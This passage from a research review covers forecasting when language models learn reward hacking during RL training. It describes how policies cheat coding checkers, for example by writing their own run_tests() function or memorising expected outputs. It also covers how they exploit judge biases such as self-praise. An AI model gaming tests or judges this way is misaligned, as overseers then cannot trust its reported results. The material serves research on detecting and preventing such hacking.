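A similar case arose by accident at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing number of goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers generated without the personality prompt. OpenAI does not give the starting frequency, so the case cannot be placed on the curve. But it shows that a reward with a broad purpose can favour a single odd word that researchers would be unlikely to include in a list of patterns to count.

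### Rare exploits that training did not pick up

Several coding experiments suggest that many rare exploits stay rare throughout a typical run. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the program that checked the solutions. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the check passed. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

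The team then fine-tuned three models that had not learned to cheat, using about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. All three models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B later cheated in 80–90% of answers at their peak, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. Small samples taken at the start of reinforcement learning would have looked much the same for all three.

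The starting rate of cheating still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. In every model, cheating began later with 5% than with the larger shares. All three versions of Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating in about 80% of answers, but for both Qwen models, the 5% version levelled off at a lower rate than the other two.

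The UK AI Security Institute ran a comparable test with more realistic programming tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents that described three ways to cheat. This taught the models about the exploits but mostly did not make them more likely to cheat. During later reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to cheat in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. All four models learned to cheat when the prompts described the exploits.

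EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train Qwen 3 models on coding problems with flawed checkers, using different hyperparameters and mixtures of exploits. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheating was a real attempt to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests missed.

These results do not refute Prime Intellect, because a longer run might have reached the exploits eventually. Geodesic's toy policy always converges on the behaviour with the highest reward if it has unlimited time and exact updates. With a limited number of samples, simulated runs from the same starting point ended with different behaviours, depending on what the policy drew in the first few steps. Whether a run of fixed length will learn a rare exploit is therefore best treated as a matter of probability.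 A probe that finds no exploits gives only an upper limit on their starting rate, and a team would need an actual estimate of that rate to estimate the probability.

### Estimating a rate too low to count

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. It draws samples from another distribution, called the proposal, in which the event is more common. It then weights each occurrence by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to its probability under the proposal.

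In 2026, EleutherAI applied this to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The proposal supplied the opening words of the reasoning, chosen to lean towards an exploit, and the model under study finished the answer by itself. For a single problem, with m attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

(1/m) Σ E_i · p(y_i)/q(y_i).

Here y_i is the opening used in attempt i, p(y_i) is the probability that the model would begin that way on its own, and q(y_i) is the opening's probability under the proposal. E_i is 1 if the finished answer exploits the checker and 0 otherwise. The estimate for a type of exploit is the average over its problems.

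The formula is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every opening that the model can. This means that its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong.

Suppose a policy exploits a checker by accident in 3 answers out of 10,000, and deliberately in one out of 100 million. A proposal built from deliberate reasoning produces a deliberate exploit half the time and an accidental one once in a million draws. A thousand draws will contain about 500 deliberate exploits, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the estimated exploit rate will usually be about 10⁻⁸. About one time in a thousand, the draws will include an accidental exploit with a weight of 300, which raises the estimate to 0.3. The estimates average to the true rate over all repetitions, but nearly every one is 30,000 times too low.

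Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimates generally need about e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence between the distribution of interest and the proposal. For a rare event, the distribution of interest is the original model's distribution conditioned on the event. In the example, nearly all occurrences of the event are accidental exploits, D is about 13.8 nats, and the team would need more than a million draws. Sampling the policy directly gives a D of 8.1 nats and requires about 3,300 draws, so a poorly chosen proposal can require 300 times as many draws as direct sampling.

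In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replaced this rule of thumb with an exact condition. The estimate converges to the true rate only if the number of draws grows much larger than the weight of a typical occurrence divided by the true rate. The condition is hard to check in practice because someone who has never seen a typical exploit cannot calculate its weight.

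### Too low early, about right late

EleutherAI tested its estimates on GPT-OSS-20b as the model learned to exploit flawed code checkers. Each problem had a flawed checker and a secure one, and an answer counted as an exploit if it passed only the flawed one. For the earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the team also measured the true exploit rate by drawing 64 answers to every problem.

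| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times lower than the measured rate. That rate comes from only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 2 in 100,000, is thousands of times the estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. From checkpoint 44 onwards, the two were within a factor of six of each other. The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability but can happen here because the method doesn't cap the weights.

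A team that relied on the first estimate, 3.0 × 10⁻⁹, would have wrongly concluded that a run of 59,000 answers had about a 0.02% chance of containing even one exploit. At the measured rate, it would contain about 17. By the time the estimates became usable, exploits were common enough to count directly.

EleutherAI found the reason by reading exploits the model had produced without a supplied opening. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of these had no exploit-related words in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. In these cases, the model had tried to solve the problem and happened to write code that passed the flawed checker. The supplied openings leaned towards exploitation from the first words, so early in training they did not capture how most exploits came about, much as in the invented example.

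A checker that evaluates only the finished code rewards accidental exploits as readily as deliberate ones. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because reinforcement learning could start from the accidental ones, and a probe that tests for signs of intent would miss them.

Longer openings led to exploits more often but did not solve the problem, because the model was even less likely to produce them itself. At the first checkpoint, 5-word openings led to an exploit 4.1% of the time and 100-word openings 18.6% of the time. The model would have produced a typical 5-word opening only about once in 7 million attempts, and a 100-word one essentially never.

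### What the trend could predict

The change in the estimates between checkpoints was more informative than their level. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would later exploit that type in more than 10% of answers. The model crossed that threshold in 6 of 16 cases. The AUROC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. With openings from an unrelated model, it was 0.63 with two and 0.82 with three. Openings written by a prompted Claude model did no better than chance.

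EleutherAI regards this test as too easy. Most of the negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data, so the test mainly measured whether slopes could distinguish a model that was learning exploits from one that was not. Only two negatives came from the exploit-trained model itself. Both had lower slopes than all six positives, which would happen one time in 28 if the ordering were random. A team watching a single run would have the harder task of distinguishing exploits that will spread from those that won't within the same training run.

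The model also learned by supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits rather than by reinforcement learning. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve and allowed many more experiments. But fine-tuning shows the model exploits at every step, so the experiment leaves out the search that determines whether a reinforcement learning run finds a rare exploit.

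If the trend does hold up in reinforcement learning, a short training probe would be the place to measure it, because a trend requires at least two checkpoints and samples of the starting policy come from only one.

### Better estimators, simpler events

Newer methods address the weakness that EleutherAI ran into. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this weakness under-coverage, meaning that the proposal gives too little probability to some of the ways the event happens. Their proposal is a copy of the model adjusted to make the event more common. A penalty limits the adjustment when a few large importance weights begin to dominate the estimate.

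They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2, a small and old model, 128 samples per estimate were enough to get within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the true value 95% of the time, on average, for events rarer than one in 10 million. That sample count excludes the computation needed to build the proposal. Many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token, whereas an exploit can be a whole program with many unrelated ways to write it. The larger of the two models in the study had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

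In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a separate proposal. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, using the model's internal activations to choose them. This method doesn't require guessing in advance how an exploit will begin, but it could still drop answers too early if they look harmless until the last line, as many of the accidental exploits did.

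Extrapolation is another option when the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of a set of prompts was to produce a harmful answer, and used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A team could in principle use the same approach to estimate how exploitable the worst prompt in its training set is.

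All three methods estimate rates for a fixed model, but in reinforcement learning the rate starts to change as soon as the judge rewards the first exploit.

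## Reading the first 60 training steps: planted judge biases in CHERRL

A short stretch of real training lets a team watch an exploit become more common. But the results are hard to interpret with an ordinary judge, because it has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by planting one known bias in the judge. Their test environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), trains a policy against this judge and records how the policy learns to exploit the bias.

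### A flaw of known size

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model judge grades each answer against a written list of criteria. CHERRL uses two judges. One grades normally and gives a clean score between 0 and 1, which serves as the gold score. The other only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature, and returns b = 1 if it does and b = 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

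proxy score = clean score + α·b.

In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the feature is worth as much as half the quality scale.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Wang and colleagues planted four types of bias in each dataset, one per run, which made eight settings:

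- **Lexical:** particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone:** blessings and similar warm phrases.
- **Self-praise:** remarks that the answer is good or meets every requirement.
- **Format:** a fixed structure, which on VerInstruct meant dividing the answer into three parts.

### Measuring the gap and the drift

At each training step, the team recorded the proxy–gold gap, averaged over all the sampled answers. The two scores differ only by the bonus, so the gap equals α times the share of answers in which the second judge finds the feature. With α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that the second judge finds the feature in one answer in five.

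CHERRL measures feature drift as the share of high-scoring answers that show the shortcut, which it detects with fixed pattern-matching rules. The scores are proxy scores, which already include the bonus, so this share can be much higher than the share among all answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers show the shortcut, and the bonus lifts all 10 into the top 20. Half of the high-scoring answers then show it, but the gap is only 0.05.

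To find the onset, the team averaged each measurement over a five-step window and looked for the first step at which both passed their thresholds. They did this with every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four drift thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the 12 results as the onset, and used the earliest and latest as a range around it.

Neither threshold requires the clean score to fall, so this onset marks the spread of a shortcut, which may begin before quality suffers. The shortcut first appears before this onset. Team members read high-scoring answers from shortly before the onset, without knowing which step they came from. In five of the six runs where exploitation began, they saw at least a weak form of the shortcut in most of those answers.

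The gap threshold also makes the onset depend on α by arithmetic alone. A gap of 0.10 requires a third of answers to have the feature when α is 0.3, but only a tenth when α is 1.0. In the VerInstruct format runs, the larger bonus moved the onset from step 316 to step 262, although the three-part format had spread to 20% of high-scoring answers at almost the same step, 171 and 169. In the HealthBench lexical runs, the larger bonus did make the feature spread faster, moving the 20% mark from step 139 to step 80.

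### An odds ratio from the first 60 steps

Wang and colleagues suspected that a policy adopts a shortcut sooner if the shortcut tends to appear in good answers. They tested this on the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets. Counting an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, they calculated

odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut among successful answers) / (odds of the shortcut among unsuccessful answers).

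For an invented example, take 6,000 answers:

| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 60 | 1,940 |
| Unsuccessful | 200 | 3,800 |

The odds that an answer contains the shortcut are 60/1,940, or 0.031, among successful answers and 200/3,800, or 0.053, among the rest. The odds ratio is 0.59, where 1 would mean no association, so the shortcut is more common among unsuccessful answers.

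Exploitation began in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (range) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

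The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in the expected direction would occur about 3% of the time. Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset, and mismatches appear only when the datasets are combined.

The relation predicts the order of the onsets but not the step at which each occurs. A probe that stopped at step 60 would end only eight steps before the first onset, where a team would most need warning, and by then a simple count of the shortcut would probably show it rising anyway. For the self-praise runs, the probe would end about 400 steps before onset, and a forecast that early would be useful if it held up.

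### Why a link with good answers could matter

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training makes successful answers more likely, along with whatever else those answers contain. This gives an extra boost to a shortcut that often appears in successful answers and slows the spread of one that appears mostly in poor answers.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) demonstrated the effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with a reward that ignored the shortcut. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test, while those whose hints had been right 10% or 25%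 of the time were hardly influenced by them.

For a fixed property of answers, Soubki and colleagues show that the change in its frequency from one update is exactly

Cov(ω, s),

where ω is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and s is 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it does not. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Calculating ω requires the updated policy, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues say explicitly that it does not forecast a training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

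With one added assumption, the equation gives a rough idea of how much the odds ratio should matter in CHERRL. Suppose each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its proxy score lies above the average. The frequency p of a shortcut then changes per step by

c·p(1 − p)(α + δ),

where δ is the average clean score of answers with the shortcut minus that of answers without it, and c depends on the learning rate. The bonus and the link with quality simply add together.

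If 40% of answers without the shortcut succeed, and the clean score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an odds ratio of 1.09 gives a δ of about +0.02 and an odds ratio of 0.53 gives about −0.14. With α = 0.5, the first shortcut would then spread only 1.4 times as fast as the second, but the latest onset in the table came seven times as late as the earliest. The real effect of this reward difference may be even smaller, since more than tripling α on HealthBench brought the lexical shortcut to 20% only 1.7 times as fast.

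Starting frequency could easily produce a larger difference. Under the same formula, a shortcut that begins in one answer in 10,000 takes about five times as long to reach 20% as one that begins in 5% of answers. The two earliest shortcuts were friendly closing remarks, which are common in chatbot answers to medical questions. Announcements that the answer is excellent are presumably less common. The odds ratio doesn't account for frequency, and it may have tracked the onsets partly because the shortcuts that went with good answers also happened to be common.

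### Six points and a second look

Most of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs. The rank correlation among the other four runs is only −0.4. The data therefore support the claim that self-praise had a low odds ratio and took hold late, but they give little evidence that the odds ratio can rank other biases.

Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with different values of α and calculated the odds ratio over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60:

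| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct format: onset | 316 | 301 | 262 |
| Odds ratio, 30 steps | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Odds ratio, 60 steps | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| HealthBench lexical: onset | 133 | 91 | 70 |
| Odds ratio, 30 steps | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Odds ratio, 60 steps | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The lexical shortcut took hold much earlier at every α, so it should always have the higher odds ratio. It does in only one of the six comparisons, the one in the main results (α = 0.5, 60 steps). These comparisons are between datasets, where the relation was already weakest. The odds ratio may still work within a single dataset, but the evidence for that is two sets of three runs.

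Sampling error could explain reversals of this size. In the invented example above, with 260 uses of the shortcut, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from 0.44 to 0.79. Rarer shortcuts would have wider intervals, and a shortcut that never appears has no odds ratio. Each setting also had only one run at α = 0.5, and identical runs can reach onset at different steps.

Pooling 60 steps can also create an association. Suppose 10% of answers show a shortcut and 30% succeed in the first 30 steps, and these figures rise to 20% and 50% in the next 30. Even if shortcut and success are unrelated within each half, the pooled odds ratio is 1.18, because both are more common later. A shortcut that is already spreading would therefore tend to have a higher odds ratio, and would also reach onset soon, without one causing the other. The lexical odds ratios rose between 30 and 60 steps at every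 α, which fits this explanation, but the format odds ratios fell. Calculating the odds ratio separately at each step and then averaging would remove the problem.

The published comparison also includes no odds ratio for the two settings where exploitation never began, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, so the relation is untested there. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in their domains for the policy to discover them within the run. If so, a team needs to know how often a shortcut appears before it can learn much from the odds ratio. The exposure score from Lyu and colleagues includes frequency, and comparing it directly with the odds ratio on these eight settings would be a useful test of both.

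Finally, a bias with a low odds ratio can still do serious damage. On a test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training on the clean score alone. After training on VerInstruct, it scored 27.3 with the lexical or format bias and 23.7 with the self-praise bias. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias on HealthBench, where the policy ended at 36.1, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 43.2 to 44.4 with the other two biases. The shortcuts with the latest onsets therefore did the most damage, although they had less time to do it. This fits the collapses that Egashira and colleagues saw with features that correlate with wrong answers.

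### How fast a shortcut spreads after onset

The time before a bias takes hold and the speed of its growth afterwards are separate properties, which Wang and colleagues call discoverability and exploitability. Self-praise took hold late but then spread quickly, so a team that waited for the first clear signs would have had little time to react. In five of the six runs, the shortcut became at least 40% more frequent in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the three-part format on VerInstruct.

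With α = 0.5, the lexical shortcut on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps. The format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, though this was measured with heavier smoothing.

To find out why, the team asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias, and had the biased judge check the results. The model succeeded in 100% of attempts for lexical features, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. They conclude that a shortcut spreads more slowly if the policy has trouble producing it. In the runs with other values of α, more than tripling the bonus left the growth of the format almost unchanged, which suggests that the reward was not the limiting factor and that the policy's ability plausibly was.

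However, only one of the biases that took hold was hard to produce, so these runs are not enough to tell how growth depends on the success rate. The policy also produced the format 66% of the time on request but only 30% of the time by step 311 of training, so it had not yet reached the limit of its ability. The test is still attractive as a probe because it requires no training, and a team could run it on any feature it suspects its judge favours.

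### Replacing the planted parts

With a natural judge, a team would have neither the clean score nor α, and it would have to estimate both.

A separate gold measure would have to replace the clean score, which would make the gap noisier. In CHERRL the same clean score appears in both terms of the gap, so its errors cancel, but the errors of two separate measures would not. If the measures are on different scales, the team should look at how the gap changes from its value at step 0. The gold measure matters even more for the odds ratio, because a biased judge will pass answers for having the feature. In CHERRL, judging success by the proxy score with the same cutoff of 0.5 would have counted almost every answer with the shortcut as a success.

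The team could estimate the equivalent of α by adding the feature to a few hundred existing answers and measuring how much the judge's score rises on average. This is easy for a closing phrase and harder for a structure that affects the whole answer. Most natural biases probably raise the score by less than half the scale, which would tend to delay their onset and make them less visible in a 60-step probe.

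The clean score itself may be biased, since it comes from a language model. Two members of the team graded answers from 24 sampled steps and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average. This is reasonably close, but the clean judge could still consistently overrate some kinds of answer. If it favours long answers, that preference is in both scores and does not show up in the gap between them.

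Feature drift measures only the features that someone chose to count. To look for unknown ones, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs without being told about the planted bias. In all six runs, its estimated onset fell inside the range or within six steps of it. But the agent compares early answers with late ones, in which the shortcut is obvious, and a log that stops at step 60 contains no such late answers.

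Other agents reported changes that nobody had planted, including longer answers and more emoji. In the HealthBench self-praise run, a coding agent based on Claude Haiku blamed growing length and put the onset at step 158, about 300 steps before the official one. The study counts this as an error because its reference for that run tracks only self-praise. Neither the gap nor the drift measurement could show whether the policy had also begun to exploit a preference for length.

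## Simulating large runs from small ones: SimHack

When exploitation begins depends partly on luck, which single runs like those in CHERRL cannot reveal. Deng and colleagues therefore forecast a distribution of onset steps, defining onset as the point when at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Their tool, SimHack, uses a few small training runs to learn how exploitation spreads, then simulates larger runs that nobody has carried out.

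The forecast is for a particular recipe, which consists of a starting policy, an ordered set of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate. The forecaster may sample answers from the new starting policy but may not train it.

### Two loopholes and a program that detects them

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. The 325 runs covered 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU hours. Most runs used 992 problems with what the team calls the overwrite loophole. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the model's code, but the prompt doesn't show the function. If the model writes its own `run_tests()`, a flawed check runs that version. Code earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the flawed check, so cheating earns the same reward as solving the problem.

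A program labels every answer a hack, correct, or "other". An answer is a hack if its code passes its own tests but fails the real ones. Even when the code works, an answer is also a hack if its tests would accept a placeholder that always returns 0, would reject a known solution, or are weaker than the real tests. The remaining answers are correct if they pass the real tests and "other" if they don't.

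Another twenty runs used a second loophole, called lazy, in which the flawed check covers only the examples printed in the prompt. A policy can exploit it by memorizing the expected outputs.

### What the simulator keeps track of

SimHack stores three probabilities for each prompt, one for each category of answer, and does not use the model's weights. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting values for the overwrite problems from 1,024 answers per problem. That is about a million answers in total, or 17 times as many as an average training run in the dataset generates.

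One simulated training step works as follows.

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step, usually 16.
2. For each prompt, randomly draw the numbers of correct, hacking and other answers from its stored probabilities.
3. Convert the rewards into advantages as GRPO does.
4. Use the learned coefficients to update the probabilities of all prompts, including those outside the batch.

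A simulated run repeats this for as many steps as the real run would have. Running the simulation 100 times gives 100 onsets, which together form the forecast.

The coefficients act on logits, here the log of the ratio of a behaviour's probability to that of "other". Additive coefficients shift a logit by an amount that depends on the answers in the batch. Multiplicative coefficients scale how far a logit has moved since training began, so they can speed up or reverse a change. At the first step no logit has moved, so only the additive coefficients have an effect. A smoothing term then carries part of each update into the next.

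Rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. With 992 prompts and two behaviours (correct and hacking), there are 1,984 combinations, so modelling the effect of each on every other separately would take about 3.9 million coefficients. SimHack instead gives each combination two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences others and one for how it responds to them. To calculate the size of one combination's effect on another, SimHack multiplies the first's influence list by the second's response list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The team chose these numbers to make the answers recorded in the reference runs as likely as possible.

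### One update by hand

The following example uses invented coefficients and leaves out the smoothing. Prompt P is in the current batch and prompt Q is not. The policy writes 16 answers to P, of which 3 are correct, 1 is a hack and 12 are neither. All 16 compile, so the correct answers and the hack earn 3.5 each, and the other 12 earn 0.5 each. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30, which gives each answer that earned 3.5 an advantage of 1.73.

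Averaged over the 16 answers, the signal for correct answers is 3 × 1.73/16 = 0.32, and the signal for hacking is 1.73/16 = 0.11. Suppose the correct signal raises the logit for correct answers by its own size on P and by half its size on Q, while the hacking signal raises the hacking logit by 4 times its size on P and 3 times its size on Q. The ratio of hacking to other answers then grows by a factor of e^0.43 = 1.54 on P and e^0.32 = 1.38 on Q.

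| | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt P, before | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| Prompt P, after | 25.1% | 7.0% | 67.9% |
| Prompt Q, before | 5.0% | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Prompt Q, after | 5.8% | 1.4% | 92.8% |

Hacking became more common on Q even though the policy wrote no answers to it. It also increased proportionally more on Q than correct answers did, because the invented coefficients let hacking transfer between prompts more easily. That assumption is plausible for the overwrite loophole, since the same fake test function works on every problem, while each problem needs its own correct solution.

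If each answer has a 5% chance of being a hack, 44% of simulations will have no hack among the 16 answers to P. If 3 of those answers were correct and 13 were "other", the same calculation would lower the chance of hacking on P to 4.6%. Two simulations with identical settings can therefore be at 7.0% and 4.6% after one step, and later steps can widen the difference.

### Eight recipes for a larger model

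For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model and trained that model ten times with each recipe.

They compared SimHack with a direct estimate from real runs. They randomly split each recipe's ten runs in half, used the median onset of one half as a forecast, and took the median of the other half as the truth. They repeated this with 100 different splits and judged SimHack against the same held-out halves.

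| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 (same recipe as the small runs) | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
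| 64 answers per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 versus 0.67. With only eight recipes, a 95% confidence interval around 0.85 is roughly 0.36 to 0.97.

The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that few or none of the runs, real or simulated, reached onset. When a run didn't reach onset, the team recorded its last training step as the onset, so both forecasts would be exactly right. Predicting that a recipe will not reach onset is useful, but it is different from predicting when onset will occur. Over the other seven recipes, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

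The row for random order 2 is the cleanest test of transfer between model sizes, because only the size changed. SimHack can account for differences in how the models behave before training, since it measures the larger model's starting behaviour directly and uses the smaller one only to estimate how behaviours respond to reward. Reading the onset off a smaller model would miss these differences. Against one of the judges studied by Raychev and colleagues, policies of different sizes peaked hundreds of steps apart. But SimHack has no term for size itself, so its forecast would be wrong if a larger model learned much faster from the same rewards. The two models here are from the same family, and one is about seven times larger than the other.

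SimHack had a much smaller advantage in predicting early onsets. Deng and colleagues also compared forecasts of the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. A cautious team would plan around this step rather than the median. Their loss for this forecast counts an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. SimHack's average loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for the five real runs. The real runs did better on three of the seven recipes with nonzero errors, and they would have done better on average without the recipe that put the most-hacked prompts last.

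### How a simulator can beat real runs

Suppose ten runs of one recipe reach onset at steps 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 130, 150, 180 and 220. One way to split them puts 60, 70, 80, 110 and 220 in the first half, with a median of 80, and the rest in the second half, with a median of 130. Using the first median to forecast the second gives an error of 38%. A simulator that predicted step 105 without using any real runs of the recipe would miss the second median by 19%.

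The five-run estimate has no systematic error, but five runs are too few to average out random variation. SimHack averages over 100 simulations, which removes nearly all the randomness from its forecast, but errors in its equations may make the forecast consistently too high or too low. In this test, random variation in the five-run estimate caused more error than any bias in SimHack.

SimHack also uses more data from each run. The five real runs contributed only one onset each, while the reference runs contributed the category of every answer at every step, typically 256 answers per step. So the comparison does not show that small runs are better evidence than large ones. A team with five runs of its target recipe could fit SimHack to the full records of those runs and might well get a better forecast than either method in the table.

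This result is close to the best the test can show. In the example, the two halves had medians 50 steps apart, and a forecast exactly between them missed each by 25. A single forecast for both halves has to miss them, on average, by about half the difference between them. SimHack's average error is 48% of the five-run estimate's. Much of the remaining 11.3% error therefore probably comes from luck in the held-out runs, and measuring the simulator's own error would take more real runs per recipe.

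The same figures give a rough estimate of how much single runs vary. If onsets follow a bell curve, an average difference of 27% between two five-run medians implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 40% around the typical onset. If two recipes had typical onsets at steps 100 and 130, one pilot run of each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, and the medians of five runs each would do so about a fifth of the time. A team with a fixed probing budget would therefore learn little from one long pilot about which recipe is safer, unless the recipes differ greatly.

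Runs can also differ in what the policy learns to exploit. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. All 60 runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, with 30 runs for each of two ways of asking for the number. After 600 GRPO steps, one version declared its answers complete and worth full marks, another wrote hyphenated word salad, and others claimed humanlike feelings. This was a toy project, and a judge that changes along with the policy probably produces more variety than a fixed one. Still, a probe run that produced one of these outcomes would have given little warning of the others.

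### Choosing the order of the prompts

Once fitted, the simulator takes almost no compute to rerun, so a team can use it to search for a safer training recipe. Deng and colleagues simulated various prompt orders, including some they had designed to delay hacking. They then trained the model with the four designs that had the most promising forecasts and with four simpler orders: random, most-hacked prompts first, most-hacked prompts last, and easiest first.

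On average, the four chosen designs reached onset 96.6% later than the four simpler orders. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct answers without a hack, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, which suggests that the delay was not just due to the policy learning more slowly.

Across the eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. If the simulator and real training both placed all four designs after all four simpler orders, the expected correlation would be 0.76 even if the order within each group were random. The result therefore supports using SimHack to separate good orders from poor ones, but provides little evidence about finer distinctions. Since the team trained only the designs with good forecasts, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the simulator's choice on the delay from the effect of the designs themselves.

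Hacking started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers to them are too rare to compete with hacks. Lyu and colleagues likewise found exploitation only on hard prompts. If a team trains in this order, the first few dozen steps are a particularly misleading probe because they contain only easy problems.

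Onset also came earlier when the policy wrote more answers to each prompt, which gives a rare hack more chances to appear. But with the same number of prompts per step, a step with 64 answers per prompt generates four times as many answers as a step with 16. If onset came in half as many steps, it would come after twice as many answers, so teams that compare recipes by total answers generated might rank them differently from teams that compare them by steps.

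### When a higher starting rate means a later onset

Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more often before training can take substantially longer to reach onset. This seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's keyword experiments and Lyu and colleagues' exposure scores, in which more common patterns generally took hold sooner.

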